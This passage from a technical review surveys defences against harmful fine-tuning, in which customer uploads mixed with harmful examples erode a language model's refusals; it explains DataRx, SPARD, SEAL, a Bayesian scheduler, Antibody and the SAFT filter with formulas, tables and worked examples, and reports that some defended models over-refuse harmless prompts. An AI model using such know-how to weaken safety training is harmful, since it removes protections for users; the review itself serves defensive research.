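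DataRx turns this yes-or-no test into a score. It starts with 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. At each layer l, it averages the model's activations at the end of the refusals to get a centre rₗ, and does the same for the compliant answers to get a centre cₗ. The refusal score of any request and answer, written d, is

sₗ(d) = cos(hₗ(d), rₗ) − cos(hₗ(d), cₗ)

where hₗ(d) is the activation at the end of d. The score is higher when the answer looks more like a refusal to the model. DataRx averages it over all layers, which avoids having to decide which layer matters most. The model being protected then writes its own answer to each candidate request, and DataRx computes

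gap = average refusal score of the safety example − average refusal score of the model's own answer

and keeps the examples with the largest gaps. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model how to deface Mount Rushmore, for instance, its own answer scored −0.10 and the refusal in the dataset scored 0.14, for a gap of 0.24. For the question about the insect, the model's own refusal scored 0.16 and the supposedly safe answer −0.11, for a gap of −0.27. So the score favours requests that the model handles badly, and it also pushes mislabelled examples to the bottom of the list.

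Zhang and colleagues tested the score on their seven tasks, which include mathematics, medical questions and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from BeaverTails and from Aegis, another public safety dataset. The table gives the ASR averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety examples | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
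|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, behaviour-aware | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, behaviour-aware | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

DataRx had the lowest average in every comparison, and task accuracy usually changed by no more than about two percentage points. But for Llama-3 and Mistral, a random sample from Aegis protected better than the best selection from BeaverTails. On Aegis, just spreading refusals over categories of harm achieved most of what DataRx did. Providers should probably look for a good source of refusals before they worry about how to rank them.

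Another trial compared the full score with the refusal score of the safety example alone, which ignores the model's own answer. On Llama-3, using the full score instead of the refusal score lowered the ASR from 3.4% to 0.7% with Aegis and from 6.7% to 3.2% with BeaverTails. Including the model's own answer in the score therefore helps, though ranking examples only by how clearly they refuse also left the ASR fairly low.

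DataRx can also choose among synthetic safety examples. Using it to choose among those from *GR-SAP*, rather than choosing at random, cut the ASR from 12.0% to 3.4% on Llama-3 and from 10.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2.5, but only from 53.7% to 50.3% on Mistral.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the proportion of safety examples while training on school mathematics problems. Safer models generally over-refused more. With randomly chosen BeaverTails examples, the models became less safe as the proportion rose, and DataRx reduced this effect. A small amount of Aegis data lowered the ASR a lot, but in some runs a larger amount raised it again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the chosen examples covered too narrow a range of harms, so the model overfitted to them. *GR-SAP* takes a more cautious approach, drawing half of its safety examples from cases that are difficult for the model and half from easy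 ones.

All these runs of DataRx and behaviour-aware sampling used harmless customer data. They show how to limit accidental damage, but provide little evidence of how well either method works when a tenth of the uploaded examples are harmful.

### Balancing relevance and diversity

In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested uploads that mixed task data with harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. They chose the safety examples as a set so that the examples would not repeat one another.

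Each candidate i has a relevance qᵢ, the highest cosine similarity between its embedding and that of any example in the upload. In a first experiment on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples from BeaverTails, the ASR fell from 68.8% with safety examples of low relevance to 11.4% with moderately to highly relevant ones. It rose to 16.6% when the safety examples were extremely similar to the upload, with an average similarity of about 0.94. Chen and colleagues attribute this rise to redundancy, because safety examples concentrated on the same few harms leave others uncovered.

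To balance relevance against variety, they use a determinantal point process, a rule for choosing subsets that gives higher probability to subsets of dissimilar items. The probability of choosing a set C is

P(C) ∝ det(L_C) · ∏ qᵢ^(2β)

where L_C is the matrix of similarities between the examples in C, the product runs over those examples, and β sets how much relevance counts. The determinant measures how much space the examples' vectors span. For two examples with cosine similarity c, it equals 1 − c², which is 0.75 when c is 0.5 but only 0.02 when c is 0.99. A near-duplicate therefore adds almost nothing, however relevant it is. Chen and colleagues set β to 4, so raising one example's relevance from 0.90 to 0.95 makes the set about 1.5 times as probable. The exponent has to be large because 69% of the candidates in one trial already had a relevance above 0.9. Finding the best set exactly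 would take too long, so the program adds one example at a time, always the one that increases the determinant the most. That took 0.12 seconds.

SPARD also changes the training itself. Instead of adding the safety loss to the customer's loss, it treats safety as a limit, and trains on the customer's data while keeping the loss on safety examples at or below a threshold τ. After each step on the customer's data, the program computes the loss L on one safety example. If L is no higher than τ, training goes on. Otherwise, the program moves the weights from θ⁺ to

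θ_new = θ⁺ − α·g, with α = min((L − τ)/‖g‖², η)

where g is the gradient of the safety loss. If the loss changed in a straight line, the fraction would give the smallest correction that brings it back down to τ. This is the projection step. The cap η prevents overly large corrections, which otherwise lowered accuracy on the task.

The table shows the effects of the choice of examples and the projection separately. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems mixed with each of four kinds of harmful data in turn, and added safety examples equal to 3% of the upload. The ASR is the share of answers that a judge model graded above 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged over the four kinds of data. The ASR was 19.0% for the original model and 87.9% after fine-tuning without a defence.

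| Choice of safety examples | Simply mixed in | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the upload | 82.1% | 58.8% |
| Random | 73.6% | 15.9% |
| Most similar to the upload | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| Relevance and diversity | 74.9% | 9.5% |

When Chen and colleagues simply mixed in the safety examples, their selection method did no better than random choice, and all four versions left the model badly damaged. The projection made most of the difference, and balancing relevance and diversity helped only when the projection was used. SPARD is therefore only partly a data-based defence, and a provider that cannot change its training program is unlikely to gain much from the selection rule alone, at least at this contamination ratio and dose.

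Overall, though, the method did well. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 85.8%, against 86.8% with undefended fine-tuning, and training took 8% longer. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the ASR fell from 91.4% to 12.1%. Both defended models had a lower ASR than the originals, so they refused more than before. Chen and colleagues did not report how many harmless requests they refused.

The experiments may also overstate the benefit of choosing relevant safety examples. Chen and colleagues measure relevance against the whole upload, including the harmful examples, and a safety example about a crime is more likely to resemble a harmful example than an arithmetic problem. In their plot of the embeddings, the examples with the highest relevance cluster tightly around the attack data. The safety examples and the harmful examples also came from the same four collections. One of these gives both a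 safe and a harmful answer to each request, so some safety examples may have answered the attacker's requests. A real provider would seldom have such a close match. When the upload is unlike any of the provider's safety examples, the relevance scores become nearly equal and the method chooses for diversity alone.

### Should safety data resemble the customer's task?

The results from *SPARD* suggest that safety data work better when they resemble the upload. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite, that refusals last longer when the safety data differ from the customer's task.

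Hsiung and colleagues studied the data used in a model's original safety training. Companies rarely publish this data, so the researchers trained their own models. They taught the base Llama-2-7B model to follow instructions with 52,000 conversations, mixed with refusals of harmful questions from BeaverTails. Different versions used the refusals most similar to a later fine-tuning task, those least similar to it, a random sample, or all 7,774. They measured similarity as the cosine between the examples' last-token activations. They then fine-tuned every version on the task without adding any of the refusals.

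The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests after fine-tuning that a moderation model labelled harmful. The first three columns are for models with 5,000 refusals, which gave harmful answers about 7% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Most similar refusals | Random refusals | Least similar refusals | All 7,774 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
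| 100 openly harmful pairs | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |

Dissimilar refusals held up better in three of the four rows, but only by three to five percentage points. They did worse against openly harmful pairs, although Hsiung and colleagues describe their advantage as consistent. The differences were sometimes larger on other models. After fine-tuning on summaries, Llama-2-13B gave harmful answers 80.3% of the time with similar refusals and 70.0% with dissimilar ones. The tables don't report variation across repeated runs, so the small differences are somewhat uncertain, though most are in the same direction across five models. Using all the refusals helped Llama-2-7B more than choosing the least similar 5,000.

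Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to similar data using the same parts of the network. If the customer's examples produce much the same activations as the safety examples did, training on them would change the weights that produce the refusals. To check this, they took models trained on 1,000 refusals and trained them further on openly harmful pairs. After five steps, the model with similar refusals gave 73.3% harmful answers and the one with dissimilar refusals gave 70.3%. This difference fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it.

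The two papers concern different stages of training. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, safety training ends before the customer's data arrive. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) likewise describes a fine-tuning service as two tasks that a model learns in sequence, at the risk of forgetting the first. In *SPARD*, the program can correct the model with a safety example after every training step on the customer's data.

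The same overlap can be harmful at one stage and useful at the other. A small step of size η on the customer's data changes the loss on a safety example by approximately

ΔL_safety ≈ −η · (g_user · g_safety)

where the bracket is the dot product of the two gradients. Like the cosine that Yi and colleagues measured, it is negative when the examples conflict, and the refusal then weakens. That can only happen if the two examples use some of the same parts of the network. When safety training is already over, nothing repairs this damage. When safety examples are still in use, one that overlaps with the customer's data can repair it, while an unrelated one leaves the damaged part alone. Neither team measured these products, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile their results.

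Advice about choosing the original safety data does not carry over to safety examples added later. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by applying Hsiung and colleagues' selection rules during fine-tuning, and the results are the "least similar" and "most similar" rows in the table for *SPARD*. Under projection, dissimilar safety examples were clearly worse than similar ones, with an ASR of 58.8% against 16.5%.

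Both findings can therefore be true, and a provider may be able to use both. Hsiung and colleagues also added safety examples during fine-tuning on Alpaca, without choosing them for relevance. Models still gave fewer harmful answers if their original refusals were dissimilar to the task. With plain safety examples, 17.3% of answers were harmful if the refusals were dissimilar, compared with 27.7% if they were similar. With BackdoorAlign, the figures were 5.7% and 14.7%. Neither team has combined dissimilar original refusals with relevant safety examples.

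A provider can choose new safety examples for every upload, but it finishes the original safety training before it sees any customer's file. Hsiung and colleagues suggest keeping several safety-trained models, comparing the upload with the safety data used to train each, and fine-tuning the model whose safety data least resembles the upload. In their experiments, the comparison took five to ten minutes on one graphics processor. They also advise providers to keep the original safety data private, because an attacker with access to the data could design an upload to resemble it.

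## Learning which examples to rank down

Adding safety examples to a customer's file leaves all its harmful examples in place. A provider can also use its safe data to judge the customer's examples. If training on an example makes the model worse on the safe data, that example should count for less. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to learn a weight for each example, then ranks the examples by weight and drops the lowest.

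### One optimisation inside another

SEAL needs a safe dataset of M examples and a customer's file of N examples. Each example i in the file gets an adjustable score ωᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

σᵢ(ω) = exp(ωᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ωₖ)

All the weights are positive and they add up to 1, so one example can only gain weight if others lose it. The problem to solve is then

minimise over ω: (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(ω); safe example j)

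where θ*(ω) is the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) · ℓ(θ; customer example i)

Here ℓ is the average loss per token of the answer. The second line trains a model on the weighted file, and the first line measures how well that model fits the safe data. With the best weights, a model trained only on the customer's file still does well on the safe data. This is called bilevel optimisation because one optimisation contains another.

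Solving it directly would mean training a new model for every trial setting of the weights. Some methods avoid the retraining by using second derivatives, but these take too much memory for a large language model. Shen and colleagues use a penalty instead:

p(ω, θ) = (1/N) [Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) · ℓ(θ; i) − min over θ′ of Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) · ℓ(θ′; i)]

The penalty is the difference between how well θ fits the weighted file and how well the best possible model would fit it. It is zero when θ solves the inner problem and positive otherwise. The two levels then collapse into one:

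minimise over ω and θ: (1 − γ) · (average safe loss) + γ · p(ω, θ)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fitting the file matters. It starts at zero and rises after each epoch.

### The gap between two models

Nobody knows the minimum inside the penalty in advance, so SEAL trains a second model to approximate it. The first model, θ, learns from the safe data and the weighted file, and the second, θ̂, learns only from the weighted file. Both start from the same safety-trained model. Each training step goes as follows:

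1. The program draws one safe example and one customer example, j.
2. It updates θ on both, with weight 1 − γ on the safe example and γσⱼ on the customer's.
3. It updates θ̂ on the customer's example, with weight σⱼ.
4. It computes both models' losses on the customer's example and changes the scores by

ω ← ω − α · (ℓ(θ; j) − ℓ(θ̂; j)) · ∇σⱼ(ω)

where α is the step size and ∇σⱼ(ω) is the direction that raises example j's weight fastest. If the first model fits the example much worse than the second does, the safe data are probably pulling against it, and its weight falls. If the first model fits it better, its weight rises.

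Suppose a file has three examples, all with scores of zero, so each has a weight of 0.333. The program draws the first example, the loss gap is 0.6 and the step size is 1. For a softmax, ∇σ₁ has the entries σ₁(1 − σ₁), −σ₁σ₂ and −σ₁σ₃, which are 0.222, −0.111 and −0.111 here. The program multiplies these entries by −0.6 and adds them to the scores, which become −0.133, 0.067 and 0.067. The first example's weight falls to about 0.290 and the other two rise to about 0.355.

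Once the weights have converged, SEAL uses them only to rank the examples. The provider keeps a chosen top percentage, then fine-tunes the original model on those examples in the ordinary way, with equal weights.

### The cheaper version

Training two language models side by side is expensive, so Shen and colleagues also give a version without the second one. They assume that a large enough model could fit every example in the file almost perfectly. The second model's loss would then be close to zero, and the update becomes

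ω ← ω − α · ℓ(θ; j) · ∇σⱼ(ω)

All their experiments use this version. It ranks down any example the first model fits badly, and a model might fit an example badly for many reasons besides harm.

Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 1.5 under the first model and 0.9 under the second, and a hard but harmless translation has losses of 2.0 and 1.9. The gaps are 0.6 and 0.1, so the full version mainly pushes down the harmful answer. The version that needs less compute compares only the first model's losses, 1.5 and 2.0, so it pushes the translation down further.

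The assumption of near-zero loss also looks doubtful. In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the ordinary way on the dataset from SEAL's main tests, and the model's loss on that data was 1.27.

The bottom-ranked examples that Shen and colleagues print fit this worry. Of the three from the Llama-3 run, one encourages someone to train a dog to attack people, and another just turns a data entry into a sentence about the European University Association having its headquarters in Brussels. Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the Brussels example shouldn't be ranked so low.

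### How well SEAL worked

For the main tests, Shen and colleagues built a dataset called RedOrca. It has 90,000 instructions with answers from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke bad answers from a chatbot. The safe dataset was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. SEAL kept the top 80% of RedOrca, which is almost exactly the benign share, a figure a real provider would not know.

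GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all of RedOrca. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model being tested, so 50 means no difference. The test prompts came from Anthropic's dialogues about being helpful and harmless ("chat"), from SlimOrca ("task"), and from Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions ("harmful"). DSIR, a rival method, keeps examples whose word statistics resemble those of the safe dataset. SafeInstr keeps the whole file and adds 2% to 3% safety examples.

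| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: chat, task, harmful | Merlinite-7B: chat, task, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8, 50.8, 56.3 | 60.0, 55.0, 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6, 55.8, 54.0 | 62.3, 53.0, 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0, 54.2, 64.5 | 64.4, 53.6, 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2, 53.9, 69.3 | 76.7, 55.8, 61.5 |
| SEAL plus SafeInstr | 67.2, 53.9, 77.3 | 76.4, 53.8, 64.9 |

SEAL's average win rate was 8.5 points above random selection on Llama-3 and 9.7 points above it on Merlinite, a model derived from Mistral-7B. It did about as well as the rival methods on the task and usually better on safety, and adding safety examples further improved its results on harmful requests. GPT-4 may prefer a polite, well-explained refusal to a curt one, so the win rates, unlike an attack success rate (ASR), don't measure how many harmful requests the defended models still answered.

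The provider can rank the examples with a different model from the one it fine-tunes. For Merlinite, the ranking used in the table above came from Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. Shen and colleagues also tried the smaller Pythia-2.8B as a ranker and varied the percentage of examples they kept. In the next table, "safety gain" is the average rise in win rate on the chat and harmful prompts, compared with Merlinite fine-tuned on all the examples.

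| Data kept for Merlinite-7B | Hours to train the ranker | Hours to fine-tune | Safety gain | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, ranked with Pythia | 14 | 3 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| 20%, ranked with Phi-3 | 20 | 3 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| 20%, random | none | 3 | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| 80%, ranked with Pythia | 14 | 13 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 80%, ranked with Phi-3 | 20 | 13 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| 80%, random | none | 13 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
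| Everything | none | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The best setting took 33 hours in all, about twice as long as fine-tuning on the whole file. A provider can reuse a ranking each time it trains on the same dataset, but most files sent to a fine-tuning service are new, so each needs its own ranking. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection to SEAL.

The rows for 20% are a problem for SEAL. A random fifth of RedOrca is still about 20% harmful, but it has only some 4,400 red-team examples instead of 22,000, and the model takes a fifth as many training steps. Using a random fifth raised safety by 15.2 points, slightly more than either ranker did. This may be because such a short run does little damage, which leaves a ranker little to prevent. Shen and colleagues found that with SEAL, safety stayed close to the original model's at every percentage from 20% to 80%.

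With 80% of the data kept, SEAL did much better than random selection, with 15.7 or 19.1 points against 5.0. The ranking therefore seems worthwhile mainly for a provider that wants to keep most of the customer's data. A provider willing to discard four fifths of the data could choose what to keep at random and get about the same safety, with a slightly smaller gain on the task.

SEAL did less well when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia itself. Its win rate on harmful requests was 54.5, compared with 55.5 for random selection, though on the chat prompts it was 62.2, compared with 54.2. They suggest that more capable models learn better rankings.

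### Safety or source?

In the RedOrca tests, the safe dataset and the benign examples both came from SlimOrca, and all the harmful examples came from elsewhere. A ranker could therefore do well by learning to recognise SlimOrca, without learning anything about harm. The sources should be easy to distinguish, because SlimOrca's examples are mostly set tasks with tidy answers, while the red-team exchanges are loose conversation.

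The training settings make this more likely. In the Llama-3 run, γ rose from zero by 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, so the safe examples kept more than 90% of the weight in the first model's updates. That model was close to one trained on SlimOrca alone, and the less computationally demanding version of SEAL ranks down examples to which such a model assigns low probability. The safe dataset also consisted of general instructions rather than refusals. In principle, a large model could fit all those instructions and still comply with harmful requests, and the loss gap would then have little to do with harm.

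DSIR's results count somewhat against this explanation. DSIR selects examples only by how closely they resemble SlimOrca's word statistics, and it did worse than SEAL in five of the six comparisons. But a language model's loss reflects style as well as vocabulary, so SEAL may just be better at recognising the source. A fairer test would draw the harmful and harmless examples from the same collection.

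Shen and colleagues ran one test in which the safe data and the customer's data came from different collections, with no openly harmful examples. The safe data was 49,900 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The customer's data was 49,900 examples from OpenOrca, and they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 90% that were kept. SEAL's average win rate was only 1.48 points above that of ordinary fine-tuning, while random selection's was 0.8 points above. On harmful requests, random selection scored slightly higher than SEAL (53.5 against 52.6). These results are little evidence that SEAL can find the harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals.

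### Weights that change during fine-tuning

SEAL trains a ranker, discards the weights and then starts fine-tuning. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025, not the team behind *GradShield*) combine the two stages. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler adjusts the weights while it trains the model that the customer will receive, so the provider doesn't have to choose a percentage. Hu and colleagues consider that choice a serious weakness of SEAL because the right percentage depends on the contamination ratio λ, which the provider doesn't know.

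The method treats both the model's weights θ and the examples' scores w as unknown quantities, and asks which values are probable given the safe data and the customer's file:

p(θ, w | safe data, file) ∝ p(safe data | θ) · p(file | θ, w) / p(file | w) · p(θ, w)

The last factor is the prior, which describes what the provider believed beforehand. Each of the other probabilities has the form exp(−loss), so taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses. The first term favors a good fit to the safe data, and the fraction produces the same gap between two models' losses as in SEAL. Hu and colleagues make the same approximation, setting the second model's loss to zero. They also add random noise to each gradient step, which in theory makes the final values a sample from the probable ones. In practice the procedure is close to SEAL's less compute-intensive version, except that it keeps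 the trained model.

Hu and colleagues explain more clearly than SEAL does what the softmax contributes. Averaged over the file, the change in an example's score is proportional to

−σᵢ · (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ = Σₖ σₖ · ℓₖ

An example loses weight when its loss is above the weighted average and gains weight when its loss is below it. With three equally weighted examples whose losses are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.5, and the scores move by −0.133, 0.067 and 0.067, as in the SEAL calculation above. If the program used the scores directly as weights, every example would lose weight at every step. Hu and colleagues tried this, and the model's accuracy on the customer's task was zero.

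Most of their tests fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a mixture of movie-review sentences to label as positive or negative and harmful pairs from BeaverTails. The scheduler also had 1,000 safety examples. It reduced the harmfulness score (here the percentage of harmful answers) from 33.7% to 1.2% at λ = 0.1, and from 61.7% to 1.3% at λ = 0.2. With the scheduler, the score stayed at or below 1.6% up to λ = 0.9, and task accuracy stayed above 92%. The results changed little with identity-shift prompts or with harmful data from two other collections.

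The weights explain only part of these good results. At λ = 0.3, mixing in the same safety examples without weights gave a score of 11.2%, against 1.2% with weights. That mixture had more than three safety examples for every harmful one, a far higher proportion than SafeInstr normally uses. When Hu and colleagues removed the safety examples, the score at λ = 0.1 rose to 77.9%, far above the 33.7% for undefended fine-tuning. The undefended model had already gone through separate safety training, whereas the scheduler's safety examples seem to have been used both for safety training and for learning the weights.

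The defence also depends mostly on the safety examples when the whole file is harmful, because softmax weights always add up to 1 and the scheduler can't reject every example at once. Hu and colleagues got a score of 1.8% here, but they used 5,000 safety examples instead of 1,000 to make the defence more stable.

Overlapping data may also have made the task easier. Nguyen and colleagues found that the versions of BeaverTails used by earlier papers in this line of work had overlaps between the questions for safety training, the attack and testing. They built separate sets for their own experiments. Hu and colleagues follow the earlier papers' setup and appear to use the same collection, so some of their safety examples may answer questions that also appear in the attack or test data.

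The defended model also over-refused. On XSTest it fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts, including a question about poisoning someone in a video game, and it complied with 11% of the unsafe ones. Hu and colleagues blame the original model's limited understanding of language. They give no XSTest result for a model without the scheduler, so it is hard to tell how much of the over-refusal the scheduler caused.

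With the scheduler, an epoch took 2.04 minutes, compared with 2.01 for ordinary fine-tuning. A second version replaces the separate scores with a small network of 125 million parameters that takes an example as input and outputs its score. After training on the movie reviews, this network assigned weights to a file of news articles that was not in its training data, and the resulting harmfulness score was 2.8%. If that result holds for less similar tasks, a provider could reuse one scheduler for many customers, which a SEAL ranking does not allow.

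### Comparing the answer with a refusal

*Antibody*, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, gets its weights from the model's own tendency to refuse. For each example in a batch, it compares how probable the model finds the customer's answer y with how probable it finds a stock refusal y_r:

r = log π(y | x) − log π(y_r | x)

where x is the request and π is the model's probability. A softmax over the batch then turns these scores into weights:

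weight of example i = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the weights differ. Suppose a batch contains two examples, an arithmetic problem with a score of 2 and a harmful request with a score of −1. The arithmetic problem gets about 95% of the weight and the harmful request about 5%. The program recomputes the weights at every step, so fine-tuning requires no ranking, cut-off or safe dataset.

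This should handle hard but harmless examples better than loss alone. A difficult translation may be improbable, but a refusal to translate is even less probable, so the translation's score can stay high. The formula has a problem with length, because the probability of a long answer is the product of more terms and so is usually smaller. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their derivation that all answers are about equally long, but the answers in customers' files may not be.

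The method also depends on the model continuing to refuse. If some harmful examples get through and weaken the refusals, the remaining harmful examples score higher, get more weight, and weaken the refusals further. *Antibody* tries to prevent this by changing the original safety training in two ways. It looks for model parameters at which harmful examples have only small gradients, and it trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning.

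Nguyen and colleagues added these parts one at a time while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on their mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, with λ = 0.2.

| Parts in use | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Safety training for small harmful gradients | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| The same plus batch weights | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| The same plus training to refuse after a harmful step | 1.2% | 15.1% |

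The batch weights removed about two thirds of the harmful answers that remained after the first change, but lowered accuracy by about two points. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the weights on a model with ordinary safety training, so a provider can't assume the weights would work as well by themselves.

With the full method, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time. The method was much weaker when the customer's data were general instructions from AlpacaEval: 24.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 39.5% for undefended fine-tuning and 11.4% for Lisa, which alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data. This was a single run, but part of the reason may be that answers to general instructions vary more in length than labels or short calculations do. Raising the learning rate to ten times its usual value also made harmful answers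 more common.

### Keeping the question and writing a new answer

A ranker that drops an example throws away the question along with the answer. The question may be worth keeping, since a safe answer would turn a harmful request into a safety example. Xiao and colleagues therefore extend SEAL so that the model can write new answers to some of the questions while it trains:

1. The program updates the model and the questions' weights as in the cheaper version of SEAL.
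2. It marks a share of the questions, such as 10%, for new answers.
3. At regular intervals, the current model writes one or more answers to each marked question.
4. Training continues on the new answers in place of the old ones.

If a question has several new answers, each gets a weight proportional to the probability that the current model gives it:

v_g = exp(−ℓ_g) / Σₕ exp(−ℓₕ)

where ℓ_g is the total loss on answer g. This saves the program from solving the bilevel problem again whenever the answers change.

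Xiao and colleagues also prove that selection can work better than simply mixing safe data into the file. Let A be the lowest average loss on the file among models that fit the safe data best, and let B be the smallest rise in safe loss among models that fit the file best. If the file's weight in the total training loss is more than B/(A + B), the ideal bilevel solution fits the safe data strictly better than mixing does. With A = 0.8 and B = 0.2, for example, this holds once the file has more than 20% of the weight. The ideal solution also puts all its weight on useful examples, whereas mixing always leaves some on the rest.

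The proof assumes that one model could fit the whole file perfectly, the same doubtful assumption as in SEAL's less compute-intensive version. An example is defined as useful if some model can fit it perfectly while also fitting the safe data as well as possible. A harmful example can therefore count as useful unless the safe data contain something that conflicts with it, such as refusals of similar requests. This means the theorem supports the method only to the extent that the provider has chosen good safe data.

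In the safety tests, Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RedOrca, with safe data distilled from SlimOrca. Loss on the safe data was 0.88 with equal mixing, 0.85 with SEAL-style selection, and 0.83 when the model also rewrote the answers to a fixed 10% of the questions. It fell to 0.82 when the model instead rewrote the answers to whichever 10% currently ranked lowest. This last version also cut the loss on the selected RedOrca data from 1.25 to 1.02.

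The drop in loss on RedOrca is hard to interpret. A model usually gives its own answers a high probability, so replacing the original answers with the model's own may lower the loss automatically. RedOrca also contains harmful answers, which a safe model should fit badly. The safety tests used only one new answer per question, so they don't show whether the weights choose well among several.

Rewriting answers made training take longer. In a separate test on general instruction data, training took 11.75 hours with selection alone, 13.78 hours with one new answer for each of 10% of the questions, and 30.46 hours with five new answers for each. Rewriting answers for 20% of the questions made training unstable.

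Xiao and colleagues report losses and scores on general question-answering tests, but no attack success rate. The method also doesn't check that a new answer is safe. It relies on the current model to refuse harmful requests, so if the customer's file has already weakened the refusals, the model may write another harmful answer and then train on it.

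## Filtering by the singular vectors of activations

SEAL and its successors need plenty of safe data, and they have to train a model to decide which examples to give less weight. A less demanding approach is to look for harmful examples as outliers within the file. If there are a few hundred of them among thousands of ordinary ones, the model's activations on them may lie far from the rest. Choi and colleagues used this idea in a filter called Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning (SAFT), presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. SAFT doesn't train a ranker, and it uses labels for only 100 examples.

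### How SAFT scores an example

The filter runs before fine-tuning, on the model that the provider is about to train:

1. The program feeds each of the N examples to the model and records the activation at a middle layer.
2. It averages the N vectors and subtracts the average μ from each of them, which leaves the centred vectors zᵢ.
3. It stacks these into a matrix Z, with one row per example, and factorises it as Z = UΣVᵀ.
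4. It projects each zᵢ onto the first column of V and squares the result.
5. It deletes every example whose score is above a threshold τ, and the provider fine-tunes on the others in the ordinary way.

The factorisation in step 3 is a singular value decomposition, which any matrix has. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are directions in activation space at right angles to one another. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how far the data spread along each direction, from largest to smallest, and U holds each example's relative position along them. The first right singular vector is the direction with the largest total squared projection:

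v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ ⟨zᵢ, v⟩²

Because SAFT subtracts the mean first, v₁ is also the first principal component of the activations, the term that most related papers use. The score of example i is

sᵢ = ⟨zᵢ, v₁⟩²

or, with the first k singular vectors instead of one,

sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ ⟨zᵢ, vⱼ⟩², for j from 1 to k

The method uses the 100 labelled examples to choose k, from 1 to 4, and τ, from 100 evenly spaced candidates. If they contain the same share of harmful examples as a file with λ = 0.1, only about ten are harmful, which is a small sample for setting a threshold.

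Choi and colleagues used the activation at the start of the answer because it separated harmful from benign examples better than the activation at the end. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at that point reflects the question and almost nothing of the answer. Two training examples with the same question therefore get nearly the same score, even if one answer is safe and the other is unsafe.

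### A worked example

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the file has six examples. The benign ones, A to D, lie around the origin, and the harmful ones, E and F, lie to the right. The average of all six is (2, 0).

| Example | Activation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, benign | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| B, benign | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| C, benign | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
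| D, benign | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| E, harmful | (6, 1) | (4, 1) | 16 |
| F, harmful | (6, −1) | (4, −1) | 16 |

After centring, the squares of the horizontal coordinates add up to 50 and those of the vertical coordinates add up to 4. The first singular vector is therefore horizontal, and each score is the square of the horizontal coordinate. Any τ between 9 and 16 removes both harmful examples and keeps all four benign ones.

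If the vertical axis stands for topic and is stretched by a factor of five, A moves to (0, 5) and E to (6, 5). The squares of the vertical coordinates then add up to 100, so the first singular vector becomes vertical, and the scores of A to F become 25, 25, 0, 0, 25 and 25. No threshold can remove the harmful examples without also removing A and B, although the horizontal gap is as wide as before. With k = 2, the scores become 14.5, 14.5, 0.5, 4.5, 20.5 and 20.5, and the filter works again. Using more vectors can therefore help when harmfulness lies along the second singular vector, but each additional vector also adds spread unrelated to harm.

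### When the score can work

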